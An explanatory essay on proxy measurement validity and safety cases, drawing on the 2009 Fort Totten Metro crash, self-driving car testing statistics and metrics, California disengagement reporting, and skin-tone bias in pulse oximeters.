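# Proxy measurement validity in physical-world AI evaluations and safety cases

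## Proxies, measurement validity and safety cases

Engineers usually rely on measurements from sensors and tests to claim that a self-driving car, a robot or a medical device is safe. Many of these measurements are proxies, meaning that an engineer measures one quantity in place of another that is harder to measure. If the two quantities aren't related in the way the engineer assumes, the measurements don't support the claim. Developers of AI models face the same problem when they infer from test scores how a model will behave in use.

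One example is the crash near Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009, when a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train and nine people died. The automatic control system had cleared the moving train to travel at up to 55 mph because its equipment showed the track ahead as empty. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains how the error occurred. At one end of each block of track, a transmitter fed an audio-frequency signal into the rails, and a receiver at the other end picked it up. A train's wheels and axles divert that signal, so it no longer reaches the receiver, and a relay drops to the position that means "occupied". On the day of the crash, a faulty transmitter was producing stray pulses, which leaked through the equipment rack into the receiver's circuits.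 The pulses resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay from dropping, so the system showed the block as vacant while a train was standing on it.

The *construct* is what a safety claim is about, here whether a train is in the block. The *proxy* is what engineers measure in its place, here the signal strength at the receiver. Engineers check a sensor or test against a *reference measurement*, which is the best available measurement of what the sensor or test is meant to measure. For a stretch of track, someone can get one by going to see whether a train is there. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as a measurement of the construct.

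Nobody can directly observe a driver's attention or the risk that a robot arm will injure someone. Several kinds of indirect evidence must justify a proxy for constructs like these. Psychologists worked out how to assemble such evidence because they could directly observe hardly anything they wanted to measure.

### Where construct validity comes from

Psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century often validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outside measure they accepted as correct. That is enough for an employer who only needs a block-sorting test to predict job performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the case where no available criterion is good enough to define the quality a test is meant to measure.

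Their worked example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but it is weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which should correlate with ambition. The investigator can therefore drop ambition as an explanation and has stronger grounds for interpreting X as a measure of anxiety, even though no one has observed anxiety itself.

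Cronbach and Meehl also pointed out that a proxy can replace the reference it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading every time, and the kinetic theory of heat later explained why the mercury expanded. Touch stopped being the criterion. So a disagreement between a sensor and its reference does not by itself show which is wrong.

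Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) unified the separate types of validity into a single concept. Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score and act on it, not of the test itself. By this account, a sensor is valid to some degree for a particular interpretation of its output, so calling it "validated" without naming that interpretation is incomplete. Whether the interpretation holds for other people and settings has to be tested each time. Messick named two main threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and respond to things unrelated to it, as the Metro's receiver did. He wrote mostly about exams, but he defined "score" broadly enough to include attributes of objects and environments.

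*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computing. One of its examples is software that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. The software predicts each patient's future cost and uses it as a proxy for need. Patients with poorer access to care had cost less in the past than others with the same needs, and in one such system only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Perfect cost records would not have changed the result, because the error was in the designers' assumption that cost reflected need. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation practice.

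### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of *content* validity shows that a measurement covers every relevant part of the construct. After the Fort Totten crash, investigators laid a shunt, a conductor that imitates a train's wheels and axle, across the rails at three points in the faulty block. The track circuit detected the shunt at the transmitter end, only intermittently at the receiver end and not at all in the middle, so it would have passed a test done only at the transmitter end.

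*Criterion* evidence comes from comparing a measure with an outside measure that people accept as correct, taken either at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive). Investigators at Fort Totten could make a concurrent comparison because the relay still showed a vacant block while both wrecked trains lay in it.

*Convergent* evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. An axle counter, which counts wheels into and out of a block, works on a different principle from a track circuit, so agreement between the two would be some evidence that both correctly detect whether the block is occupied. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives false security. Two track circuits on one faulty rack, for example, could agree because they share the fault.

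*Discriminant* evidence shows that a measurement does not respond to things other than what it is meant to measure. The Metro's engineers looked for such evidence after the crash. From late October to the end of December 2009, technicians tested 1,482 track circuits for stray oscillation. They found 82 in which it appeared in both transmitter and receiver, and in eight of these it was severe enough to need correction.

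*Consequential* evidence concerns what happens when people act on a measurement. The Metro's control software raised about 3,000 alarms a week for circuits that seemed to have missed a train. Managers had classed these alarms as minor because flickering circuits caused so many of the system's alarms, and the computer cleared any that a controller left unanswered for 60 seconds. A measure can also harm people its designers forgot. A kitchen counter set by standing height is too high for a cook in a wheelchair, even if the height was measured accurately.

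Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case in American schools, where judging teachers by their students' test scores encouraged them to "teach to the test".

Messick wanted these aspects treated as lines of evidence on a single question, not as separate validities, and he did not want consequences to become a separate item on a checklist. Some lines of evidence may be missing if the rest are strong. Jacobs and Wallach, who distinguish seven aspects, also treat construct validity as a matter of degree.

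*Reliability* is something else: the consistency of a measurement when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error,

measurement = h + error,

and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. Now suppose the person keeps on a pair of shoes with 3 cm soles. Every measurement becomes h + 3 + error, and the mean approaches h + 3 however often anyone repeats the exercise. Repetition cures random error, which is a problem of reliability. It does nothing for systematic error, which is a problem of validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as judges of text, draws the line in the same place. The Metro's fault was of the systematic kind. According to the investigators' synopsis, which IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash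 Was Failure of Both Track Circuits and Safety Culture* quotes, spurious signals had been making the circuit read vacant in error since maintenance work five days before the crash.

### Safety cases and defeaters

A valid measurement does not by itself show that a system is safe. A safety case is the document that is supposed to connect measurements to that conclusion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false; evidence, which consists of observations, test results and records; and an argument for why the evidence, if sound, makes the claims believable.

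A safety case for the Washington Metro might have made the top-level claim that the control system keeps trains apart, supported by the claim that every block with a train in it reads "occupied". The evidence would have been records of shunt tests. To explain why those records were enough, the argument would have had to say that a shunt behaves like a wheelset and that the tested positions represent the whole block. It would also have had to state, and therefore defend, the assumption that the electronics do not change between tests.

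How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on whether it would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter safety arguments, recommend a measure that compares the probability P of seeing evidence e if claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

For a track circuit, the claim might be "the block is empty" and the evidence "the relay reads vacant". With invented but reasonable figures, a healthy circuit reads vacant 99% of the time when the track is empty and 0.1% of the time when a train is on it, which gives the evidence a weight of about 0.998. If a faulty circuit reads vacant 99% of the time whether or not a train is there, the weight is zero. The controller sees the same vacant reading from either circuit. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise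 against putting numbers into the formula, and think that rough judgements of "low" or "high" capture most of the benefit.

A *defeater* is a reason why a step in a safety case might fail even though its evidence is true. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between undercutting and rebutting defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, as when a developer cites checks on the previous version of a system to vouch for the current one. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The Metro had such evidence from 2005, when trains twice came close to colliding near Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to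 detect a stopped train. The transit authority responded with a better test procedure, which would have exposed the Fort Totten fault, but the NTSB found that none of the technicians it interviewed was familiar with the procedure.

A certificate of compliance establishes less than a safety case. It records that a product met the requirements of a standard, but doesn't include the committee's reasons for thinking those requirements sufficient. A system can fail even when components meet their specifications. After the Fort Totten crash, investigators tested 15 safety-critical relays, and all of them worked within specification. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) traces the rise of safety cases to disasters such as the Windscale nuclear accident and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, in industries that already had safety standards, though these were often based on prescriptive codes.

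Vehicle regulation is now moving the same way. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars. It takes effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach. In March, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts put less weight on fixed test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and the monitoring of cars in service (GlobalAutoRegs session report). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

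This shift does not by itself improve the proxies. A standard sets the same proxy for every product, which at least lets buyers compare them. A safety case leaves more of the choice to the manufacturer, who has an interest in concluding that the product is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard confirmation bias as a natural hazard of the method and recommend a systematic, documented search for defeaters. For a claim that rests on a proxy, that search can be organized around four questions that follow the path from the sensor to the claim.

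1. *Does the signal show the physical state?* The Metro's receiver failed here. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen from light shone through a finger, faces the same question with every patient.
2. *Does that state predict the harm?* A train in the block ahead plainly bears on the risk of collision. Hard braking by a self-driving car is just as real and easy to record, but whether it foretells crashes needs separate evidence. A proxy for a later harm is called a *surrogate*.
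3. *Does the test stand for real use?* A shunt at one end of a block did not stand for a train in the middle of it, and a robot's record on a dry laboratory floor may say little about a wet kitchen.
4. *Does the number support the claim made from it?* A measurement can be right, relevant and realistic and still be too small or too narrow for the sentence that cites it. A fleet that has driven too few miles for anyone to expect a death has shown almost nothing about deaths by having none.

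## Stating the safety claim and choosing what to measure

Nobody can test the claim "the car is safe". A crash doesn't refute it, since human drivers crash too, and a year without crashes doesn't establish it. A testable claim names a harm, the people who might suffer it, the operating conditions, a comparison and a level of confidence. For a robotaxi, a developer might write:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the car, driving on surface streets in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, has fewer fatal or serious-injury crashes per mile than the average human driver of a passenger car on the same streets.

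The robotaxi operator Waymo publishes comparisons in roughly this form. Legal requirements can be vaguer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 text of the state's rules for self-driving cars, requires a safety case showing that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury". The rule lists the harms but doesn't specify a comparison or a level of confidence, so the manufacturer has to supply both.

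Each choice can change the verdict. "Anyone" includes pedestrians, whom a count of airbag deployments would mostly miss. "Has fewer crashes" covers crashes caused by other drivers, which "causes fewer crashes" would exclude. The choice of human crash rate for comparison matters just as much. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Excluding them lowers the human rate, so the car has to do better to match it. The overall rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994, so a car that is as safe as human drivers in one decade may be less safe than human drivers in the next.

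### Why developers use proxies

The obvious way to test a claim about deaths is to drive and count them. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to go. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, the fleet must drive so far that a car with rate F would get there without a death only 5% of the time:

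(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3, and the formula uses the approximation ln(1 − F) ≈ −F, which holds when F, the death rate per mile, is very small. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would therefore take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

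That requirement assumes no deaths. By the report's formula, one death raises it to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 580 million. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. If the car's true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, a fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when fatal crashes are few, and it offers a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that the RAND report cites neither of two aerospace papers on the same basic problem, published almost a quarter of a century earlier.

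Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release. Developers therefore need proxies, which they can measure sooner.

The largest robotaxi fleet has now driven about the 275 million miles in the calculation. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026), so they probably passed 275 million in July. This matters most for claims about injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in reported injuries and 65 million to show the same improvement in reported crashes. One operator can therefore now use outcomes to support claims that used to need a proxy.

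The mileage is weaker evidence for a claim about deaths. The 275 million figure applies only if nobody has died, and Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, an anonymous and weak source, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. Whether such a death counts depends on the wording of the claim. The mileage total also combines miles from different cities and software versions as if one unchanging car had driven them all. A competitor's car, or a thoroughly redesigned one, has to accumulate its own miles from zero.

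Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion thinks Kalra and Paddock's question is unrealistic, because nobody launches a car knowing only its mileage. This contributor asks instead how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose, with invented figures, that before launch they see a 90% chance that the car's death rate is half the human rate and a 10% chance that it is double. A hundred million miles without a death would raise the 90% to about 98%. That is a useful gain from a feasible distance, but most of the confidence existed before launch and can only have come from proxies.

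### Three levels of measure

A component score rates one part of the system, for example by the share of pedestrians it detects or the distance between its planned path and the path a human driver took. Engineers can recompute these scores on the same recordings for every software version, and a drop shows them which part to look at. Behaviour measures, such as takeovers, stops in a traffic lane and hard braking, describe what the whole car does on the road. These events are common enough to count within weeks, and they reveal problems that arise only when the parts work together. Outcomes are crashes, injuries and deaths. They take the least argument to connect to the safety claim, but they are rare and can be counted only after the harm has occurred.

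Safety engineers call outcomes *lagging* measures because they record harm that has already happened. A *leading* measure is a valid surrogate that warns of future harm. Component scores and behaviour measures are both available early, but they are leading measures only if they are also valid surrogates. As a first step in validating component scores, researchers have checked whether a model that scores well also drives well.

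### Component scores and driving quality

In *open-loop* testing, researchers give a driving model a recording of a human's drive and compare the model's planned path, which is never driven, with the path the human took. In *closed-loop* testing, the model drives a simulated car, so each decision affects what happens next. Open-loop scores are an attractive substitute for closed-loop tests, which are slow and give results that vary between runs.

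Early evidence cast doubt on open-loop metrics. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, report that the top open-loop entry in a 2023 planning competition did poorly in closed-loop tests. They also describe a 2024 result by Li and colleagues, in which a simple neural network matched the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road or traffic.

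Wang and colleagues then collected published results for models that other researchers had given both open-loop and closed-loop tests. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. Most of the open-loop scores came from NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that checks a planned path for progress as well as for collisions and other faults.

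| Open-loop measure | Models | Correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM overall score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |

Distance measures error, so a good proxy would have a correlation close to −1. The seven pairs of figures printed in the paper give about −0.14 rather than −0.36, but with so few models, neither value can be distinguished from chance. The NAVSIM overall score does much better. It multiplies the collision and drivable-area scores by a weighted average of the others, so a planned path that causes a collision can score zero however smooth it is.

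All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, so the last row doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters little. The closed-loop driving score also reflects things other than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under one of the two scoring protocols, two slow-driving penalties (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

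SafeDrive had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight models but ranked only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for excessive caution. That explanation is doubtful because they also say that the protocol behind these eight results moves penalties for slow driving into a separate efficiency figure.

A proxy that ranks different models well might still mislead a team choosing between versions of its own model. *iPad* (2025), which presents a driving model of that name, compared 20 checkpoints from the model's training. As closed-loop performance improved, the open-loop progress and overall scores rose, but the collision and time-to-collision scores fell. The paper suggests this happened because the other cars in the open-loop test replay their recorded movements and never react. Wang and colleagues also cite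 work at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures as researchers scaled up models of one design, but the relationship did not hold between designs.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, gives further reasons for the disagreement. An open-loop test only puts the model in situations that a competent human driver reached, but a model that drives for itself must also recover from its own small errors. Open-loop scoring can also penalise a good manoeuvre because the human chose a different one. The survey calls NAVSIM-style scores proxy evidence and recommends pairing one measure from real recordings with one closed-loop test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. Bench2Drive is itself a simulation, so even the 0.90 correlation is between two proxies. None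 of these studies compared scores with crashes on real roads.

### Disengagements in California

A disengagement is a switch out of automated driving, typically because the test driver takes over. For about a decade, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements to the state, and the counts served as a public measure of safety. The last annual release under that system (California DMV, 2026) covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

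According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old rule required companies to report any deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The reported total therefore depended on how a company instructed its drivers. For example, two companies might test identical cars for 100,000 miles each. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over five times. The second company appears ten times better, even though its testing is more dangerous. A company could also lower its total by testing less, or its rate per mile by choosing easier roads.

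Companies could also differ in what they did after a takeover. Kalra and Paddock describe developers analysing a takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. A company that reported only the takeovers it judged to have prevented a crash would report far fewer than one that reported them all.

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacement reports become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the count began on the day of adoption. Companies that test with a driver must report each month every takeover made in response to a *system failure*, meaning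 a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must report these takeovers "irrespective of the results of simulations" of what would have happened, so they can no longer omit a takeover because a simulation showed no harm.

Driverless test cars have nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so the state counts immobilisations instead. Companies must report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. They must also report their miles, and every braking event above a fixed threshold on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

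The new failure count is narrower than the old one, but it still depends on judgement. If a car misjudges a cyclist while all its equipment is working, the company has to decide whether that was a malfunction. The company may still avoid having to file a report if the driver waits to see whether the system recovers. The mileage and braking figures are harder to skew because the rules define them in physical units.

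California also requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply to deploy a light vehicle commercially. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would be compatible with a rate as high as 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures. That much testing can expose major faults, but it can't show that the car crashes less often than a person does. To show that, the application depends on the safety case, and therefore on the proxies the manufacturer chooses for it.

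## Checking a sensor against a reference measurement

Once a developer has chosen a proxy, someone has to check that the sensor behind it reads correctly. This check can miss errors even when the sensor estimates a physical quantity and a good reference measurement exists. Manufacturers compare pulse oximeters with such a reference before selling them, but devices that passed still miss dangerously low oxygen more often in people with dark skin. The accuracy figure that regulators relied on is an average over everyone tested, and the error barely affects it.

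A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. The body's oxygen supply also depends on how much haemoglobin there is and how fast the blood flows. For the reference measurement, a nurse or doctor draws blood from an artery and a co-oximeter measures its saturation. The needle often hurts, and the sample describes only one moment, so hospitals rely mostly on the clip. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of emergency patients with chronic obstructive lung disease, only 1.1% of whom had an arterial test.

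### How the device turns light into a percentage

The clip shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940 nanometres) into the finger, and a detector measures how much gets through. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light than haemoglobin with oxygen does, and less of the infrared. Skin, bone and veins also absorb light, but the amount stays nearly constant, whereas the arteries swell with each heartbeat and absorb more. The device therefore splits each signal into a pulsing part, AC, and a steady part, DC, and calculates

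R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared).

Dividing by the steady part should cancel the effect of anything that doesn't pulse, including skin. A higher R means less oxygen.

Tissue scatters light in ways that are hard to predict, so manufacturers need experimental data to convert R to saturation. They lower the blood oxygen of healthy volunteers in a laboratory, measure the saturation of arterial samples (SaO₂) and fit a curve relating it to R. The simplest curve is a straight line, SpO₂ = C₁ − C₂ × R, where SpO₂ is the oximeter's estimate and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With illustrative constants of 110 and 25, an R of 0.6 gives a reading of 95% and an R of 1.0 gives 85%.

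A pulse oximeter's calibration curve is accurate for people whose fingers affect light the way the calibration volunteers' fingers did. About 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, according to *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026).

### How melanin disturbs the reading

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared. If melanin only dimmed each beam by a fixed fraction, AC and DC would shrink by the same fraction and R would stay the same. Putcha and colleagues tested this in Hampshire pigs, which have dark and pale patches of skin side by side. Sensors on the two patches measure the same animal's blood, so differences in illness or treatment can't explain a difference in the readings.

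The researchers reduced the oxygen in the gas that two pigs breathed until their saturation fell from 100% to about 70%, and took roughly ten arterial samples during the decline. R rose less steeply on dark skin than on pale skin. The infrared signal responded similarly to falling oxygen on both, but the red signal responded less on dark skin.

A flatter response causes an error that grows as the patient's saturation falls. With the illustrative constants above, a fall in true saturation from 95% to 85% should raise R from 0.6 to 1.0. If melanin removes a quarter of that rise, R reaches only 0.9 and the device shows 87.5%, which is 2.5 points too high, even though its reading at 95% was exact.

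The experiment was small, with two pigs and six usable trials. Its sensors measured reflected light, whereas a finger clip measures light that has passed through the finger. The researchers also used the same brightness on both patches, so a weaker signal on dark skin may account for part of the difference.

Benner and colleagues propose that melanin causes errors in oximeter readings by changing the average wavelength of the red light. Each light-emitting diode in an oximeter produces a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the red light that reaches the blood has a longer average wavelength than the light that left the diode. At longer red wavelengths, haemoglobin with oxygen and haemoglobin without it differ less in how much light they absorb, which would make R too low and the reading too high.

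On this account, calibrating on dark-skinned volunteers would only reverse the error, giving people with light skin readings that are too low. The remedy would be a light source with a single wavelength, such as a laser. The pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* found no evident pigment bias in a laser device but did find one in conventional oximeters. In a JAMA viewpoint reproduced in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about how skin affects oximeters and why only some models seem to respond to pigment.

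### Bias, precision and A_RMS

To compare an oximeter with arterial blood, testers subtract SaO₂ from SpO₂ for each pair of measurements. The average of these differences is the *bias*. Their standard deviation (SD) is the *precision*, so, confusingly, a low precision figure is good. Regulators combine the two into one figure, the accuracy root mean square:

A_RMS = √(bias² + SD²).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in a 2023 discussion paper that recently cleared oximeters typically had an A_RMS of 2 to 3 percentage points. In testing, about 66% of readings fell within 2 to 3 points of the arterial value and about 95% within 4 to 6.

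This figure can hide a bias that affects only one group. In an invented example, 85% of the people in a test belong to group A, for whom the device has no bias, and 15% belong to group B, for whom it reads 2 points too high on average. The SD of its errors is 2 points in both groups, and the device passes if its A_RMS is below 3.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 85% | 15% | 100% |
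| Bias | 0 | +2 | +0.3 |
| SD | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| A_RMS | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Readings above 92% when true saturation is 88% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 4.3% |

Group B's A_RMS is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. The pooled A_RMS is the square root of the weighted average of the two groups' squared A_RMS values, √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 8) = 2.1. The device passes comfortably and would pass even if the testers scored group B separately.

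The last row covers patients whose true saturation is 88%, low enough to need attention. If the errors follow a bell curve, group A's readings centre on 88%, and a reading above 92% is more than two standard deviations above that centre, which happens 2.3% of the time. Group B's readings centre on 90%, so 92% is only one standard deviation above the centre. Readings exceed it 15.9% of the time, so the device misses low oxygen about seven times as often in group B.

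A much worse device would also pass on the pooled figure. Group B's bias could grow to almost 5.8 points before the pooled A_RMS reached 3. At a true saturation of 88%, the device would then read above 92% for about 81% of group B.

Squaring the bias also discards its direction. If the device read 2 points too low for group B, its A_RMS would still be 2.8, but it would miss only about 0.1% of those patients. It would instead raise more false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary oxygen treatment. To judge the device's safety, a buyer needs the bias and SD for each group near the saturation at which doctors act, or the rate of missed cases.

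### Missed cases in patients

US hospital records show a gap like the one in the example. Researchers looked for *occult hypoxaemia*, a true saturation below 88% while the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, in patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital between January and July 2020. They found it in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and circulation barely changed the result. In an older set of intensive-care records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients.

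The example's last row shows how often the device misses low oxygen when a patient has it, while the hospital percentages show how often a patient's oxygen is low when the reading is reassuring. The hospital percentages also depend on how common low oxygen is among the patients, so they can differ between groups even if the device performs equally well for each. The records also had only the race patients reported, not measurements of skin tone, and a reading and its blood sample could be up to ten minutes apart.

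Martin, Doidge and colleagues dealt with most of these problems in the EXAKT study (*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, 2026). They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients for home use. Between June 2022 and August 2024, staff in 24 intensive care units put up to two of the devices on each patient's fingers, waited for the readings to settle, recorded them and immediately took an arterial blood sample. The study covered 903 patients and 11,018 pairs of measurements, and the researchers oversampled patients with darker skin.

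They also measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records colour, on the back of the hand. From its readings they calculated the *individual typology angle*, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*),

in degrees, where L* is lightness and b* is yellowness. Skin with an L* of 70 and a b* of 20 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light. If L* is 30 instead, the ITA is −45°, which counts as dark.

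At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical patient with dark skin (ITA −44°) than for one with light skin (46°). The researchers also counted readings above 94% in patients whose true saturation was 92% or less. Under health service guidance, people at home were to seek medical help at 94% or below, so these readings would not have prompted a call. The devices missed between 1.2% and 26.9% of these low-saturation cases in light-skinned patients and between 7.6% and 62.2% in dark-skinned patients, and the same device had the highest rate in both groups.

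A_RMS showed no clear pattern across skin tones. Most of it was random error, as in the invented example, so a difference in bias of about a point barely changed it. All five devices also read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so the upward shift from dark skin made readings less accurate for patients short of oxygen and sometimes more accurate for patients with enough. Averaging over both groups partly hides the errors at low saturations, which matter most.

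The choice of oximeter mattered more than skin tone in some comparisons. The worst oximeter missed low oxygen in light-skinned patients (26.9%) more often than the best one did in dark-skinned patients (7.6%). Oximeters that tended to read low missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms, so a low miss rate alone doesn't show that an oximeter is accurate.

EXAKT's main weakness is that its patients were critically ill and on ventilators, while the devices were designed for people at home. Poor blood flow to the fingers, which is common in intensive care, can make the skin-tone error larger. Only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples showed a saturation below 88%, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases.

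### Sleep apnoea

A finding published in November 2026 concerns falls in oxygen. Doctors grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, partly by counting the breathing events that lower the oximeter reading by at least 4%. A device that always read 2 points too high would still measure these falls correctly, because subtracting one reading from the other would cancel the error. But a flattened response like the one on the pigs' dark skin would make the falls look smaller. For example, a device that shows four-fifths of every fall would show a true fall of 4.5 points as 3.6, and the event would not count.

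Researchers at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham analysed two large American studies in which sensors had also recorded airflow. The share of breathing events that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). The researchers found no comparable difference when they scored severity by heart rate instead. Among Black participants, the heart-rate score was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen scores had no significant association with these outcomes.

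This pattern fits a sensor error, but it's weaker evidence than EXAKT. Airflow and heart rate are not reference measurements of oxygen, so the comparison can't rule out that the same breathing event actually lowered oxygen less in some participants. The researchers also compared people by race, not by measured skin tone.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's guidance *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended that manufacturers test on ten or more healthy adults, including at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. It didn't define dark skin, and manufacturers were free to ignore the recommendation.

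Many public summaries of approved devices don't mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 767 summaries for 17 related terms. At least one term appeared in 4.1% of the summaries from 1996 to 2012 and in 25% (67 of 268) of those from 2016 to 2024. Some manufacturers may have tested diverse groups without saying so in the summary, so these figures are a better measure of disclosure than of testing.

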